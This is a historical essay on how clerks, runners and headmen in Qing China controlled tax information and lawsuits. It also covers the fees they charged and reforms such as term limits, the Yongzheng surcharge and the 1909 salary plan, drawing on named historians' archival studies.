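Magistrates and their superiors did not always act on what they knew. In *State Revenue Extraction and Local Collection Expediency in Qing China*, Xu (2025) describes a dispute between Luyi and Zhecheng, two counties in Henan. In 1669 the state put former estates of Ming princes under the ordinary land tax. According to Luyi's gazetteer, a clerk in Zhecheng and another in the prefectural office then shifted the tax on 131 *qing* of Zhecheng land (about 880 hectares) to taxpayers in Luyi. The tax came to 736 taels a year.

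Zhecheng's gazetteer gives a different account, in which a 1665 survey found far too much land on the Luyi side and too little on the other, and the Luyi land supervisor himself proposed the transfer to avoid a fraud investigation. The compilers on each side were defending their own county, and Xu does not settle which account is right.

People from Luyi complained to the province repeatedly. In 1736 their magistrate took their side and argued that Zhecheng should look for its own hidden land. The Board of Revenue in Beijing accepted that Luyi people had reason to feel unfairly treated, but thought Zhecheng could not afford to pay more. In 1750 three men stopped the Qianlong emperor's procession to give him a petition. One of them, Kong Xingze, paid 0.038 tael per *mu* on his own land and another 0.018 for Zhecheng. The emperor approved punishments for Kong and one of his companions, and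 the tax did not change.

If Luyi's account is true, two clerks started a false charge that lasted more than two centuries. They could not have kept it going that long by themselves; higher officials knew about it and left it in place because it helped the province meet its quota. Xu also points out that the state chose not to learn more about land, banning even provincial surveys after 1740. When the compilers of Luyi's 1896 gazetteer found tax figures that did not match, they asked the old clerks, who could not explain them either.

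### Finding untaxed deeds through lawsuits

The tax on land sales gave magistrates a stronger reason to look for information. In Sichuan, the counties kept most of the revenue. The Board of Revenue estimated in 1894 that a large county there collected 30,000 to 50,000 taels a year from this tax, while the whole province reported only about 86,000 to Beijing.

Lai Junnan (赖骏楠, 2020), in *清代四川州县的契税治理* ("Governing the Deed Tax in the Counties of Qing Sichuan"), found eighteen deed tax cases in the Nanbu county archive for 1821–1874. Every case began with a private complaint, not with a magistrate sending clerks to inspect registers. The complainant usually wanted something else from the other party and mentioned an untaxed deed to get the magistrate's attention. Magistrates took up nearly all these complaints at once.

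In 1869 Su Qili accused a clerk and a runner of extorting money from him. The clerk replied that Su's family had never paid tax on land his father had bought. The magistrate saw from the deed that somebody had changed its date from 1832 to 1854, although one of the witnesses it named was dead by then. He confiscated the land for a temple and also fined the clerk and runner. The clerk had used his knowledge of the unpaid tax for blackmail, and the magistrate learned about the tax only because Su complained.

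The code set a fine of half the price for an untaxed deed and allowed confiscation only from buyers who had not taken over the land tax. Nanbu's magistrates ignored the difference and sometimes took land on suspicion alone. Lai counts only two cases in which they fully proved evasion. They seem to have hoped that a few harsh examples would frighten buyers they had no way of finding.

After 1908, a new provincial bureau took over the deed tax, and the magistrate of Nanbu received a fixed 7,000 taels a year for expenses. In the twelve deed tax suits that came directly to him between 1909 and 1911, he found evasion in only one. In another, he made a buyer pay the seller the agreed price but ignored the lower price the buyer had put on the deed. He could still have examined deeds and questioned witnesses, but he no longer made money by doing so.

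The staff controlled the information needed to collect the land tax, though it was scattered among hundreds of people and partly wrong. A magistrate could hardly have replaced the staff during one posting. But the collectors had their own money at stake and needed him to make taxpayers repay it. He could also reduce what a headman demanded, as one magistrate did for Jin Huanzhang, and have a runner beaten for failing to bring in the tax.

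## Who controlled lawsuits and their fees

A magistrate could reduce a headman's demand or have a runner beaten only if he heard about the matter, usually through a lawsuit. Lawsuits were also the staff's best-paid work. If clerks and runners controlled which suits reached the courtroom, they controlled both their own income and much of what the magistrate knew.

A quarrel over a fence shows how an ordinary suit went. Xu Wanfa, a tenant in Baodi county near Beijing, built a fence between his plot and his neighbour Yang Zongkui's. Yang said it stood on his land, and they came to blows. Xu went to the yamen in the tenth month of 1845. His case is one of the 628 that Huang followed from the first complaint to the last paper in the file.

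### The complaint and the stamp

Xu had to write his complaint, or plaint, on a printed form with one square for each character. Baodi's form had 288 squares. In Ba County the number fell from 336 in 1797 to 160 in the late nineteenth century, according to Yasuhiko Karasawa's counts, cited in *Women, family, and litigation in nineteenth-century Chongqing* (Xin, 2024). A plaintiff in a land or loan case also had to bring the relevant documents, and one in a marriage case had to name the matchmaker. In Baodi, a plaintiff could name at most five defendants and three witnesses.

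Officials defended these limits as a way to make people keep to the facts. Zhang Woguan, a magistrate who introduced a standard form in 1720, complained that he received more than a hundred plaints a day and that only one or two tenths of their contents were true.

An official scribe then had to stamp the form. In Ba County, the form carried a warning that the magistrate would not read a plaint without this stamp. Xin found no unstamped plaints in 617 case files from 1803 to 1873. A scribe could therefore stop a suit before anyone in the yamen had seen it. In Sichuan he charged 100 to 1,000 copper cash.

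But he did not control what the plaint contained. Karasawa concludes that in northern Taiwan litigants and other literate people drafted more than 80 percent of plaints. Other litigants went to a litigation master, who could make a family quarrel sound like a serious crime and bargain with the clerks over their fees. So the magistrate's first account of a dispute was often misleading before any clerk had handled it.

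### The document registry

The document registry (*chengfafang*) then passed the plaint from the magistrate's private quarters to one of the clerks' offices. Gou Deyi (苟德仪, 2021) describes the registry in *清代州县承发房职能考辨* ("The Functions of the Document Registry in Qing Counties"), drawing mainly on the archive of Nanbu county in Sichuan.

Handbooks for officials set out the registry's daily routine. Between seven and nine in the morning, the registry received the papers the magistrate had dealt with, numbered them and gave them to each office's duty clerk, who signed for them. Between three and five in the afternoon, it collected the offices' drafts and sent them in for approval. The registry also sold plaint forms and charged for registering them.

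The registry's most valuable power was to decide which office received a suit. Nanbu had fixed rules for this. In 1911 two clerks of the works office, Cheng Xianzhong and Zhao Dingxin, cited them in a petition and added that the eight offices should not fight over cases. But registry clerks sometimes sent suits to the wrong office for money or to help relatives and friends, and some forged the magistrate's comments. The yamen sometimes fined the registry, but these abuses continued.

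Huang Liuhong, a seventeenth-century magistrate who wrote a well-known handbook, recommended keeping two registers. Before sending a plaint out, the magistrate's own people would record the parties' names, his comment, and the clerk and runners responsible in the first register. The registry would then make its own entry in the second. If a clerk lost a plaint on purpose, it would still be listed in the first register, but someone had to compare the two to notice the loss. Practice varied by county. In Huangyan, Zhejiang, 24 of 78 surviving plaints have the registry's stamp, but in Nanbu very few do.

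Gou also found 33 suits in which clerks in Nanbu's registry drafted a warrant and the magistrate sent them out to investigate or settle the dispute. They sometimes succeeded, but most parties would not accept a settlement from them. The clerks then had to report back and ask the magistrate to hear the case himself.

### The first comment and the warrant

The magistrate could reject a plaint, but he seldom did. Huang counts 10 rejections in his 628 cases. Xin counts 9 in 617, 7 of them because the magistrate had already ruled on the same matter. The true rate may have been higher, since a yamen had less reason to keep a plaint it had rejected.

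The usual response was a short comment, often in a private secretary's words, followed by an order to summon the parties. The comment alone could end a weak case. In 1850 Zhang Guoqi told the Baodi magistrate that a father and son had kidnapped his wife. The magistrate asked why he had waited more than half a year to report it. Ten days later Zhang admitted that he had been too poor to keep his family and had himself married his wife to the son.

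Fang Dashi, a late nineteenth-century official, described how the comment usually reached the public. A secretary drafted it, the magistrate approved it, a copyist wrote it on the plaint, and a clerk copied it onto a notice for the yamen's board. People had to wait during these steps, and anyone who handled the comment could sell the news early. Fang wanted magistrates to post the approved comment first and have it copied onto the plaint later.

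If there were injuries, the punishments office examined them and attached a description, which limited what the parties could invent. In 1771, for example, two men in Ba County accused each other of causing serious wounds, which turned out to be slight. The examination also gave a clerk some influence, because a serious injury could turn a dispute about land or debt into a criminal case.

A clerk then wrote the warrant, which summarized the plaint and the magistrate's comment and listed the people the runners were to bring. He could take his time writing it, but he needed the magistrate's approval to send it out. A busy magistrate might not notice an unnecessary name, though, and every extra name gave the runners another person to charge a fee. In the fence case, Xu and Yang had both accused other people of helping the opposing side. The magistrate ordered all of them to court. Several asked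 to be excused, but he refused.

### The runners at the door

In Xinzhu, in northern Taiwan, a runner's official pay in 1888 was 6.3 silver dollars a year, while the magistrate's legal secretary received 1,000. Runners made up for their low pay by charging the people they visited. The historian Wei Guangqi lists, among other charges, fees for shoes and socks, carts and boats, food and drink, and untying a rope or opening a lock.

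The magistrate normally assigned a warrant to more than one runner, to make it harder for them to invent a story. But many of the people who went out with a warrant were not on the yamen's register. Nanbu had only 80 official posts for runners and similar staff, including sedan-chair bearers and coroners, so it could hardly have served its warrants without unregistered helpers. Runners such as Yang Feng in Changhua chose their own helpers.

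Unregistered runners let the yamen reach more villages but made it harder to find out who had done what there. A magistrate could beat the runner named on the warrant, but he would have had more trouble finding the helper who had asked for money, and he could not dismiss him, since the helper held no official post.

A suit could stop here without anyone deciding to stop it. The runners might report that the defendant was ill or had gone away, or they might report nothing. Of Huang's 628 files, 154 end with a summons and another 38 with a report that the runners could not find or bring in one of the parties. Together these make up 31 percent of the files. The share is 43 percent in Ba County, 21 percent in northern Taiwan and 15 percent in Baodi.

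These figures are an upper limit on the number of suits the runners blocked, because many people who settled probably did not bother to formally withdraw their suits. Doing so meant another petition and perhaps another trip. Huang thinks unreported settlements and runners' misconduct may each explain a substantial proportion of the files.

A Xinzhu case shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. In May or June 1888 Xiao Chunkui complained that his neighbour, Lin Jiao, had used a recent flood as cover to fill in a ditch on his own land and dig a new one on Xiao's. Two runners found no sign of a new ditch. Xiao accused them of taking bribes and asked for different runners. The magistrate kept the same men, and almost six months after their first report the surviving one said that there might be a new ditch. Xiao complained again and got two new runners, who took four and a half months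 to report that crops now covered the place and they could not tell. The magistrate told them to ask the residents, and they came back with another vague answer. He then decided to wait until Xiao petitioned again, and the file ends there.

Huang thinks Lin had bribed both pairs of runners. Lin may have, but honest runners might also have struggled to find an old ditch after a flood and a planting season. Either way, the magistrate relied on the runners' reports for a full year without going to look himself.

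In the fence case, the magistrate sent a witness with the runners to measure the two plots against the original deeds. Headmen could provide a similar check. A runner could still lie, but he needed the witness or headman to support the lie. Magistrates could also replace or punish runners, though Huang found that they rarely did. One magistrate ordered a hundred blows for a runner who failed to bring in the parties, but the suit still went no further.

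### The hearing, the ruling and afterwards

In the 221 of Huang's cases that reached a formal hearing, the magistrate questioned the parties, usually together, and mostly ruled on the spot. The staff had the least influence over the result at this step, although a clerk wrote down the testimony.

That record mattered most when a case went to higher courts. Karasawa compared the first testimonies of suspects in the Beijing area with the final reports on their cases. He found, according to Huang's (2014) summary in *Editor's Introduction*, that the writers turned dialect and coarse speech into concise official prose and removed contradictions. The eighteenth-century secretary Wang Youhuai advised magistrates to make sure the information they sent up supported their proposed verdict. Superiors who relied on the file therefore saw a tidier case than the magistrate had heard.

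The fence case was settled by mediation, without a ruling. The first hearing was inconclusive, but the measurements supported Xu. The magistrate commented that he now knew the facts and called a second session. Yang gave in before it took place. Mediators marked out the two plots, both men petitioned to end the suit, and the magistrate agreed.

When a magistrate did rule, both sides had to sign a pledge to accept the result. A man who lost a land dispute in Baodi promised not to drive his cart over his neighbour's crops again. In a loan case the pledge usually gave the amount and the date of payment. Magistrates sometimes made relatives responsible for repayment as well. If the loser broke his promise, the winner could go back to the yamen, but he had to file another petition and deal with the runners again.

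### What a suit cost

The known charges varied a good deal. The two Sichuan columns below show only the registry's fees and come from county rules that Gou quotes. The figures for northern Taiwan cover the whole suit and come from the historian Dai Yanhui, whom Huang cites.

| Charge | Jingyan, Sichuan, 1880 | Suining, Sichuan | Northern Taiwan, late Qing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaint form | 120 cash | 64 cash | 400–500 cash |
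| Registering or filing the plaint | 80 cash | 40 cash | 0.4–0.5 dollars |
| Scribe | – | – | 0.4–0.7 dollars |
| Summons | – | – | 0.3–1.0 dollars |
| Hearing | – | – | 3–4 dollars, rising to 10 or more |
| Copy of the ruling | – | 16 cash | – |

For a fairly cheap suit in Taiwan, the charges apart from the form came to:

0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 3.0 = 4.1 dollars at the lower rates

0.5 + 0.7 + 1.0 + 4.0 = 6.2 dollars at the higher rates

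The higher total is almost exactly a Xinzhu runner's official pay for a year. It leaves out witnesses' fees, meals for the runners and the cost of staying in town. Some hearings cost more than 100 dollars.

The hearing fee was by far the largest, so the staff did not gain simply by keeping people out of court. A clerk or runner could earn the usual fees by moving a suit along, or take a bribe from one side to delay it. Which paid better would have depended on the litigants. A runner would have earned more from a wealthy defendant with a weak case by delaying the hearing than by letting it go ahead.

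The clerks and runners of Ba County who petitioned against each other were mostly fighting over lawsuit fees. Bradly Reed discusses these fees in his article "Money and Justice" (1995) and in a chapter of *Talons and Teeth* on the economics of justice. He distinguishes customary charges from real extortion, although the law allowed neither.

The magistrate had his own interest in fees. Hickey points out in *Fee-Taking, Salary Reform, and the Structure of State Power* that officials collected fees from their subordinates as well as from the public, because their salaries did not cover the cost of getting and holding office. A magistrate might therefore have lost income himself if he reduced his staff's earnings too far.

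### The Three Fees Bureau

The worst fees came in homicide and robbery cases. Runners had to bring in suspects, accompany the magistrate to examine the body and escort prisoners to higher courts. The state paid them little for this work, so they took the money from the parties, or from relatives and neighbours who had nothing to do with the crime.

From the 1840s, and more often in the 1850s and 1860s, gentry in Sichuan set up "Three Fees" bureaus to pay these costs instead. The three fees were for arrests, inquests and the escort of prisoners. Lai Junnan (2019) describes the bureaus in *清末四川财政的“集权”与“分权”之争* ("Centralization and Decentralization in Late Qing Sichuan's Finances"). They raised money in various ways until 1877, when the governor-general, Ding Baozhen, assigned them a tax of around 100 cash on each slaughtered pig. Local gentry managed the funds.

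The bureau moved part of the cost of criminal justice from the people near a crime to everyone who bought pork. It also gave runners approved funds for this work, so they had less excuse to demand money from a dead man's neighbours. The three fees did not cover ordinary suits over a fence or a loan, and the parties to those suits still had to pay the staff.

Nanbu opened its bureau in 1880. The bureau took in about 5.8 million cash a year from pigs, grain measures and charcoal scales, according to Wan Haiqiao (万海荞, 2019) in *晚清四川的州县经费研究* ("County Funds in Late Qing Sichuan"). Its accounts for 1910 list fixed payments of 516,000 cash for the jail warden, 439,200 for runners and 6,000 for the punishments office. If the 80 men in official posts had shared the runners' money equally, each would have received 5,490 cash, or about 3.4 taels. Most of them had an official wage of 6 taels. The extra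 money was useful, but it could not have replaced their income from fees, and the unregistered helpers also had to make a living.

The gentry were not ideal managers. In Nanbu, the bureau also paid for schools, fees for minor officials and the province's demands, and its spending grew until the provincial government ordered cuts. The county then moved the income from grain and charcoal to an education fund. In Emei, Deng Zongyu managed both the Three Fees and the liquor tax. Officials found that he had used more than 2,000 strings of liquor-tax money because the bureau was short of money, and another 300 strings for no good reason.

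Even so, the bureaus changed who controlled the money. A runner investigating a murder now depended partly on local gentry for his expenses, and the gentry, unlike the magistrate, did not leave after a few years. In 1908 the provincial government took over the pork tax and, with it, much of the gentry's control.

### Statutes, sentiment and custom

Historians disagree about how magistrates reached their rulings. Huang finds that they mostly applied the Qing code, and concludes that they were judges rather than mediators. In 170 of the 221 cases that came to a hearing, or 77 percent, the magistrate found clearly for one side. He added a concession to help the loser save face in only 11 of those 170. In another 11 cases, he worked out a compromise between two legitimate claims.

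Will (2012), in *Adjudicating Grievances and Educating the Populace*, describes magistrates as having much more freedom. If a case called for nothing worse than a beating, a magistrate did not have to send his decision up for review, though the parties could appeal. Will argues that magistrates only occasionally referred to the statutes in such cases. He says they also relied on sentiment, reason, local custom and ritual, and often compromised so that people could go on living together.

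Part of this disagreement is about what counts as judging by the code. Huang counts a ruling as legal if it fits a principle in the code, even if the magistrate did not quote it. Will looks at the reasons officials gave. A magistrate who told a debtor to repay a loan could have been following the statute, the contract or ordinary ideas of fairness, and the result would have been the same.

They also draw on different sources. Will's main examples come from Zhang Wuwei, a prefect near Beijing who published his decisions from 1811 and 1812. Most of these cases were appeals, and Zhang chose which ones to print. One concerned Li Mei, who had illegally pawned his widowed mother's land to pay his gambling debts. Zhang referred Li's offence to the higher courts for punishment under the code. He also blamed Li's two uncles for failing to discipline him and lectured them on the duties of an uncle.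 When they asked for leniency because of their degrees, he had the local education official beat them.

Huang's files are better evidence than Zhang's long decisions of how often magistrates chose a winner, because nobody selected them to show off an official's wisdom, though Zhang's decisions better show how an official explained himself. Huang later called the Qing approach "practical moralism", a combination of moral ideals and attention to what worked, which brings him somewhat closer to Will's view. Neither historian suggests that clerks or runners chose the winner once both sides stood in front of the magistrate.

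### Deciding a case and setting the agenda

The magistrate clearly decided cases, with his secretary's help, but he shared control of the court's agenda with his staff and the litigants. They too influenced which claims reached the court, which people came with them and what he knew about them.

The staff influenced lawsuits mostly by obstructing them. A runner could stop a suit by failing to deliver a summons, but he could not rule for either side. He could do more by bringing back a false report, because the magistrate might believe it. Clerks and runners could also bring matters to the court's attention. In Ba County, a runner named Ran Gui came across some men quarrelling over a prostitute and reported them to the court.

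Even modest obstruction would have mattered. If runners blocked one in ten of the 192 suits that ended at the summons stage, they stopped about 19, nearly twice as many as the magistrates are known to have rejected. The real number could be much higher or lower. The difference between Baodi and Ba County also suggests that obstruction varied by yamen, though the two sets of files come from different periods.

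Magistrates could influence the agenda too. They set the rules for plaints, and many accepted plaints on only a few days each month so that angry people had time to calm down. They could also choose new runners or ask for a second report, but they often acted only when a litigant pushed them. In northern Taiwan, where runners were slow, people filed one petition after another to get a summons delivered. A rich family could afford repeated petitions, but someone who had to borrow money for the first plaint probably could not. Delay would therefore have hurt the poor most, even if the magistrate treated everybody fairly at the hearing.

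People's fear of the staff also affected what an official heard. In Daming, one of the prefectures where Zhang Wuwei served, a yamen runner got into a fight with some soldiers and grabbed a spade from a hardware shop. The owner was afraid to accuse the runner in front of the runner's superior, the prefect, so he accused the soldiers of stealing it. Statements that the garrison commander took and sent to Zhang helped him find out what had happened. He pardoned the shopkeeper and the soldiers, and put the runner in the cangue, a heavy wooden collar. Without the garrison's help, Zhang could have questioned only the runner, the runner's colleagues and the frightened shopkeeper.

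## Was rotation the cause? What happened when the state rotated, paid or cut the staff

The Daming shopkeeper had good reason to fear a runner who would still be working there after Zhang Wuwei had moved on. Gu Yanwu thought rotation gave clerks and runners much of their power, and he wanted magistrates to stay for life. But even a magistrate appointed for life would have had few other officials to help him and a large staff who lived on fees. Most counties had all three problems at once, so it is hard to tell how much harm rotation did by itself.

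| Suspected cause of the staff's power | What historians should find if it mattered most | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Magistrates' short stays | Weaker clerks where magistrates stayed longer | Longer postings, or fixed terms for the staff |
| The ban on local men | Outsiders who depended on their clerks even after many years in a county | Local magistrates |
| Too few salaried posts | Weaker clerks where the magistrate had more fellow officials, and unlisted helpers wherever the state cut the staff | More lawful posts |
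| Missing or unlawful pay | Fees that continued however long the magistrate stayed, and whoever did the collecting | Salaries for clerks and runners |

More than one of these explanations could be true. The Qing never tried Gu's plan, and its success would not have shown which change was responsible, because it combined life appointments, local magistrates, higher rank and less supervision. The court did limit how long clerks and secretaries could serve, twice set out to raise officials' pay, and ordered cuts in staff, but none of these measures was a clean experiment.

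### Busy counties and quiet ones

Differences between counties allow some comparison. In 1728 Jin Hong, an official in Guangxi, proposed four labels for demanding posts, and the Board of Personnel introduced them in 1732. The labels marked counties on busy highways, those with a lot of complicated business, those prone to tax arrears, and those where the people were violent and theft was common. A county could have none, some or all of the labels. Koss explains that counties with three or four were priority posts, which the governor filled, and most of the others were routine.

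A county's labels affected how experienced its magistrate was and how much help he had. In 1800, first-time magistrates were rare in Shandong's top counties. They held 32 percent of the posts in counties with three labels, about half their share in routine counties. In every transfer that Koss found for Shandong under the Qianlong emperor, an assistant magistrate's post moved from a county with two labels or fewer to one with three or four. Zouping, for example, had one label and lost its assistant to Changqing, which had four.

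Liu and Zhang's figures suggest that magistrates also left the priority counties sooner. This should make the comparison more useful for distinguishing between the two explanations. Clerks should have been strongest in the priority counties if short stays made them powerful, but in the routine ones if they gained most from inexperienced magistrates with few fellow officials.

But Koss studied where the state sent its officials and did not examine what the clerks did once those officials arrived. Even with a good measure of clerks' power, the comparison could mislead, because the heavy traffic, tax arrears or violent crime that made a county a priority would also have given clerks and runners more work to charge for.

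A fairer comparison might use counties that gained their labels through corruption. The court condemned Guo Tai, the governor of Shandong, to death for extortion in 1782. He had been selling posts, and because he could sell only those he controlled, he had more counties raised to priority status. Pu county went from no labels to three, and Chen Juecheng bought its magistracy from him for a jade plaque worth about 1,000 taels and the same amount in cash. Koss links fifteen label changes to Guo's years in the province, and many remained after he was gone.

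In these counties the method of appointment changed while the roads and the people stayed the same, so a historian could compare lawsuits and tax arrears before and after the change. The result would still be hard to interpret, because Guo picked rich counties near the Grand Canal and a magistrate who had bought his post needed to recover the money.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of a magistrate's tenure on the power of his staff. Comparing periods doesn't isolate it either, because other conditions changed too. Hickey used local gazetteers to show that by the last decade of the dynasty, 70 to 80 percent of Sichuan's magistrates were only acting and usually stayed about a year, far less than the eighteenth-century average. Shorter stays might explain any increase in clerks' power by then, but prices had also more than doubled since 1875 and the population had grown enormously.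 Men in Taiwan were already selling clerkships in the 1760s, when stays were longer.

### Local officials who did not move

The minor officials whom Brown studied offer another comparison, because they were local men and many outstayed the magistrate. They included the medical officer, the heads of the Buddhist and Daoist clergy, and the yin-yang officer, who supervised diviners. Together these specialists held between a quarter and a third of the official positions in and around county and prefectural yamens.

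A yin-yang officer received some food and clothing from the magistrate but no salary. He earned most of his living by choosing lucky dates, performing rituals and giving advice to private clients. Local diviners, who might number in the hundreds, also paid him to stay on good terms with the government. He could pay eight taels to avoid travelling to Chengdu to help with the provincial examinations, and many officers did because they could earn more at home.

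Like a clerk, a yin-yang officer was a local man who had no salary and could stay in his post for a long time. Some overcharged the people who depended on them, as a vice-prefect in Sichuan complained in 1903. But a yin-yang officer had power over diviners, not the county. He did not keep the tax registers or the criminal files, and most residents could avoid him. Long service and local ties therefore did not give a man much control over the county government unless he also had something the magistrate needed.

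This is a weak test, since nobody would have expected the supervisor of fortune-tellers to run a county. But it suggests that longer service mattered mainly because of what a clerk could learn and keep during it.

### Yearly terms in the villages

In the first half of the eighteenth century, Ba County appointed new men each year to press people for taxes, although these men were villagers, not clerks. According to the county gazetteer of 1760, few wanted the post, because whoever held it was caught between the magistrate on one side and the gentry and yamen staff on the other. The county then gave the work to the headmen, who could serve for many years.

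The magistrate, Wang Erjian, compiled the gazetteer. He preferred the new arrangement because it saved him from finding new men every year and because he thought the headmen had more authority to make people pay. Yan and Cao agree that the headmen collected taxes more effectively than the earlier village tax heads had. They suggest this was partly because the headmen served for a long time and partly because they also reported thefts and settled quarrels, which made them harder to ignore.

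A new headman could still depend on the men he replaced. In 1758 Gong Chubai, who had just taken up the post, told the magistrate that he did not yet know the work. The previous headmen, Xu Tailin and others, knew all the tricks and had not handed over the old registers and lists of taxpayers. Gong asked the magistrate to make them work alongside him, and the magistrate agreed.

The county never settled on a fixed term. Some petitions mention a change every three or six years, but Yan and Cao found that people rarely followed such rules. Wang Xingyi asked to resign in 1759, after seven years in the job, because he was over sixty and could hardly walk. Many people tried to avoid the job. Others kept it as long as they could, and Yan and Cao think these were mostly men who knew how to profit from it.

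Profit was tempting because headmen had no pay. In 1811 shopkeepers in the market of Tuzhu complained that theirs collected 100 cash from each household at three festivals a year. The headmen had also charged another 24 cash for door plates that the magistrate had issued free, and had demanded labourers and money when the governor-general passed through, although the magistrate had not told them to. The magistrate found that they had used the visit to extort money, and dismissed two of them.

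Ba County's experience therefore counts against the idea that rotating the staff alone would have helped the magistrate. The longer-serving men did the job better but also had more opportunity to abuse it. However, the county changed their duties along with their length of service, so we can't isolate the effect of tenure here either.

### Five years for a clerk

The law limited clerks to five years in post and runners to three, but yamens did not enforce these limits. Clerks passed their places to relatives or sold them, and some of the staff apparently stayed on under new names. If the limits had been enforced, clerks would have had less time to build up private knowledge, and fewer posts would have been worth buying.

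A magistrate would have struggled to catch clerks who stayed past the limit under a new name. To know that a clerk had served too long, he had to have been there when the clerk started or have an accurate list of names and dates. Eighteenth-century magistrates stayed for less than four years on average, so they had usually left before a clerk they had registered reached the limit. The next magistrate saw a new name on the register and had no easy way of knowing that it belonged to the same man. Clerks also ran the personnel office, which prepared the papers on their appointments.

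The Changhua runner Yang Feng served for thirteen years, more than four times the legal term. His case shows how badly the limit worked, but it can't show what effect rotating staff on schedule would have had. Moving magistrates from post to post made it harder to rotate their staff.

### Five years for a secretary

The court had more success with private secretaries, at least for a while. Chen explains that the Yongzheng and Qianlong emperors were alarmed by reports of cases that local judges and their advisers had mishandled, and disliked how much officials depended on these advisers. The rules of 1772 built on earlier regulations and edicts. They capped a secretary's stay at five years and kept him away from his home area. An official who broke them could lose two grades in rank, and his secretary had to leave.

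A secretary's term was easier to check than a clerk's because each yamen had only one or two secretaries, and the provinces sent Beijing yearly lists with their starting dates. Many of the secretaries listed had started recently. All 13 in Yunnan's higher offices in 1773 had started since the beginning of 1772. In Gansu at the end of 1775, the two longest-serving secretaries had been there for about three and a half years.

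The rules may have forced out men who had stayed too long, but secretaries might have moved this often anyway. Wang Huizu averaged about two years with each good employer, and some of the moves followed the arrival of a new official. The officials who compiled the lists also had good reason to make them appear to comply with the rules. The provincial authorities in Hubei and in Fengtian, in the north-east, reported no violations, yet Wang was working in his home province of Zhejiang while the rules were in force.

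The rules also did not reduce officials' need for secretaries. Chen's figures for Shandong, which cover slightly different sets of offices in the two years, give almost the same average:

1773: 199 secretaries ÷ 117 offices ≈ 1.70

1775: 216 secretaries ÷ 125 offices ≈ 1.73

An official who lost his secretary under the five-year rule evidently hired another one.

It is unclear why the court abolished the rules after only three years. The lists may have seemed hardly worth the trouble, since officials had to report on about three thousand men and mostly wrote that all was well. The rules also made a magistrate give up an experienced adviser while leaving him responsible for the next one's mistakes. The court had found it easier to move secretaries around than to do without them, and it had done nothing about the clerks who stayed behind.

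### The Yongzheng emperor's surcharge

Moving people did not change how they earned their living. The most ambitious attempt to change that came in the 1720s, but it targeted officials. *The Magistrate's Tael* (Zelin 1984) describes how the Yongzheng emperor took over an empire that was at peace but short of money. The state treasury held 8 million taels, about 27 percent of the central government's yearly tax revenue. Counties in Shandong had a combined shortfall of more than 600,000 taels, and some granaries recorded as full were half empty or did not exist.

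The emperor concluded that officials were using up tax money before it reached Beijing. They had little lawful income, so they lived on unofficial charges, including the surcharge for silver lost in melting that Gu Yanwu had complained about. The reform made this surcharge legal and fixed it as a percentage of the land and head taxes. The authorities kept the money in the province and used it to pay officials a large salary supplement, called "nourishing honesty" money, and to set up funds for public expenses such as local building projects.

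A magistrate's basic salary was 45 taels a year. Hickey puts the new supplement at between 400 and 2,000 taels, roughly nine to forty-four times the salary. Zelin argues that the extra money removed officials' need for institutionalized corruption and let them plan public works several years ahead.

The supplement went no lower than the magistrate. Brown notes that only officials from the first rank down to the upper grade of the seventh received it, and the magistrate's post was in that last grade. The yin-yang officer did not receive it, and clerks and runners did not count as officials. The reform gave officials a lawful replacement for their share of the surcharge but gave clerks and runners none, so they still had to live on fees.

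The supplement could still have weakened the staff in another way, because a magistrate with enough money of his own would not have needed payments from his head clerk and could have punished the clerk more freely. This may have happened for a time, but the advantage did not last. The state did not regularly raise the supplement as costs rose, and during the dynasty's last century the provinces kept part of it for their own expenses. County magistrates in Hunan received an average of 675 taels in 1908.

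Zelin judges that the reform failed. She blames this partly on the Qianlong emperor's mixed feelings about his father's policy, but more on the economic and social system that the government had to tax. She is explaining why officials went back to irregular charges. The reform provides no evidence of how salaries would have affected the clerks, because they received none under it.

### The salaries of 1909

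In the early nineteenth century some officials again proposed turning customary fees into lawful allowances, but the court refused. Zhang Zhidong tried it in the provinces he governed in the 1880s and 1890s, and Yuan Shikai did so in 1902, with uncertain results. In January 1909 the court approved a version for the whole country, as part of the Finance Ministry's plan to draw up a national budget.

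By then a magistrate's lawful pay bore little relation to his spending. Hickey's figures allow a rough comparison, although they come from different provinces and decades. A magistrate had at least five or six secretaries and advisers, each costing at least 500 taels a year. Liu Yu, a magistrate in Sichuan in the 1860s, estimated that his superiors expected gifts worth at least 10,000 taels.

45 + 675 = 720 taels of salary and supplement, using the Hunan average

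(5 × 500) + 10,000 = 12,500 taels for secretaries and gifts

A magistrate might also receive a few hundred taels for public expenses, but this covered little of what he needed. Many also had debts from years of waiting in a provincial capital for a post. Hickey estimates that a magistrate had to collect at least 10,000 taels in fees in an easy county and about 20,000 in a demanding one.

Under the reform, officials would first report all the fees they took. The reports would go to a new bureau in each provincial capital, where two supervisors from the Finance Ministry sat alongside provincial officials. The province would then decide which fees had paid for something legitimate, turn those into regular pay, and ban the rest. The ministry promised not to punish anyone for fees already taken.

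The ministry could not set realistic pay until officials told it what they were collecting, but officials did not want to report this until they knew what they would be paid. Some suspected that the ministry would take the money, and others did not believe the promise about punishment. They reported too little, and the province then set their pay from those low figures.

Clerks and runners made matters worse. In Zhili, the province around Beijing, regulations required officials and gentry to compile the reports together without the clerks, but the provincial assembly complained that the gentry had only a token role and that clerks were interfering. The governor of Guizhou could not find out what public business cost because the county and prefectural staff were secretive, so he guessed and set the allowance for it at half of the officials' personal pay.

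Fujian's provincial report was supposed to list what runners charged on top of five taxes. Of the 76 jurisdictions it covered, 26 gave no figure for the land tax and 18 gave none for any of the five. An official who wanted to replace those charges with wages would not have known how much to pay.

The new salaries improved on the old ones, but most were still too low. In Zhili, Governor-General Chen Kuilong divided them into two parts, one for an official's household and social obligations and the other for the yamen's private secretaries, labourers and repairs. Several other provinces copied this division. Counting both parts, magistrates in Fengtian would have received between 8,907 and 17,572 taels. In Shanxi the range was 2,700 to 6,200, well below Hickey's minimum.

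Some provinces also meant to keep part of the money. Magistrates in Hubei reported an income of 575,000 taels, but the province planned to pay them only 512,000. A magistrate who sent in all his fees would probably have got less back, so he had good reason to withhold some.

Nobody seems to have considered paying salaries to clerks and other yamen employees. Hickey finds this striking, because officials knew very well how much of the fee-taking went through these employees. He suggests that officials had despised the staff for so long that they never thought of paying them properly. Salaries would also have been difficult to arrange, because most of the staff had no lawful post to which the state could attach one.

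When the reform abolished some of the fees collected by clerks in the Jiangxi provincial treasurer's office, the clerks raised others. According to a newspaper report of February 1911, they collected at least 200,000 taels a year and had admitted to between a tenth and a fifth of it. The province banned the fees they had admitted to. By early 1911 they had raised their other charges by 30,000 taels, enough to make up the loss.

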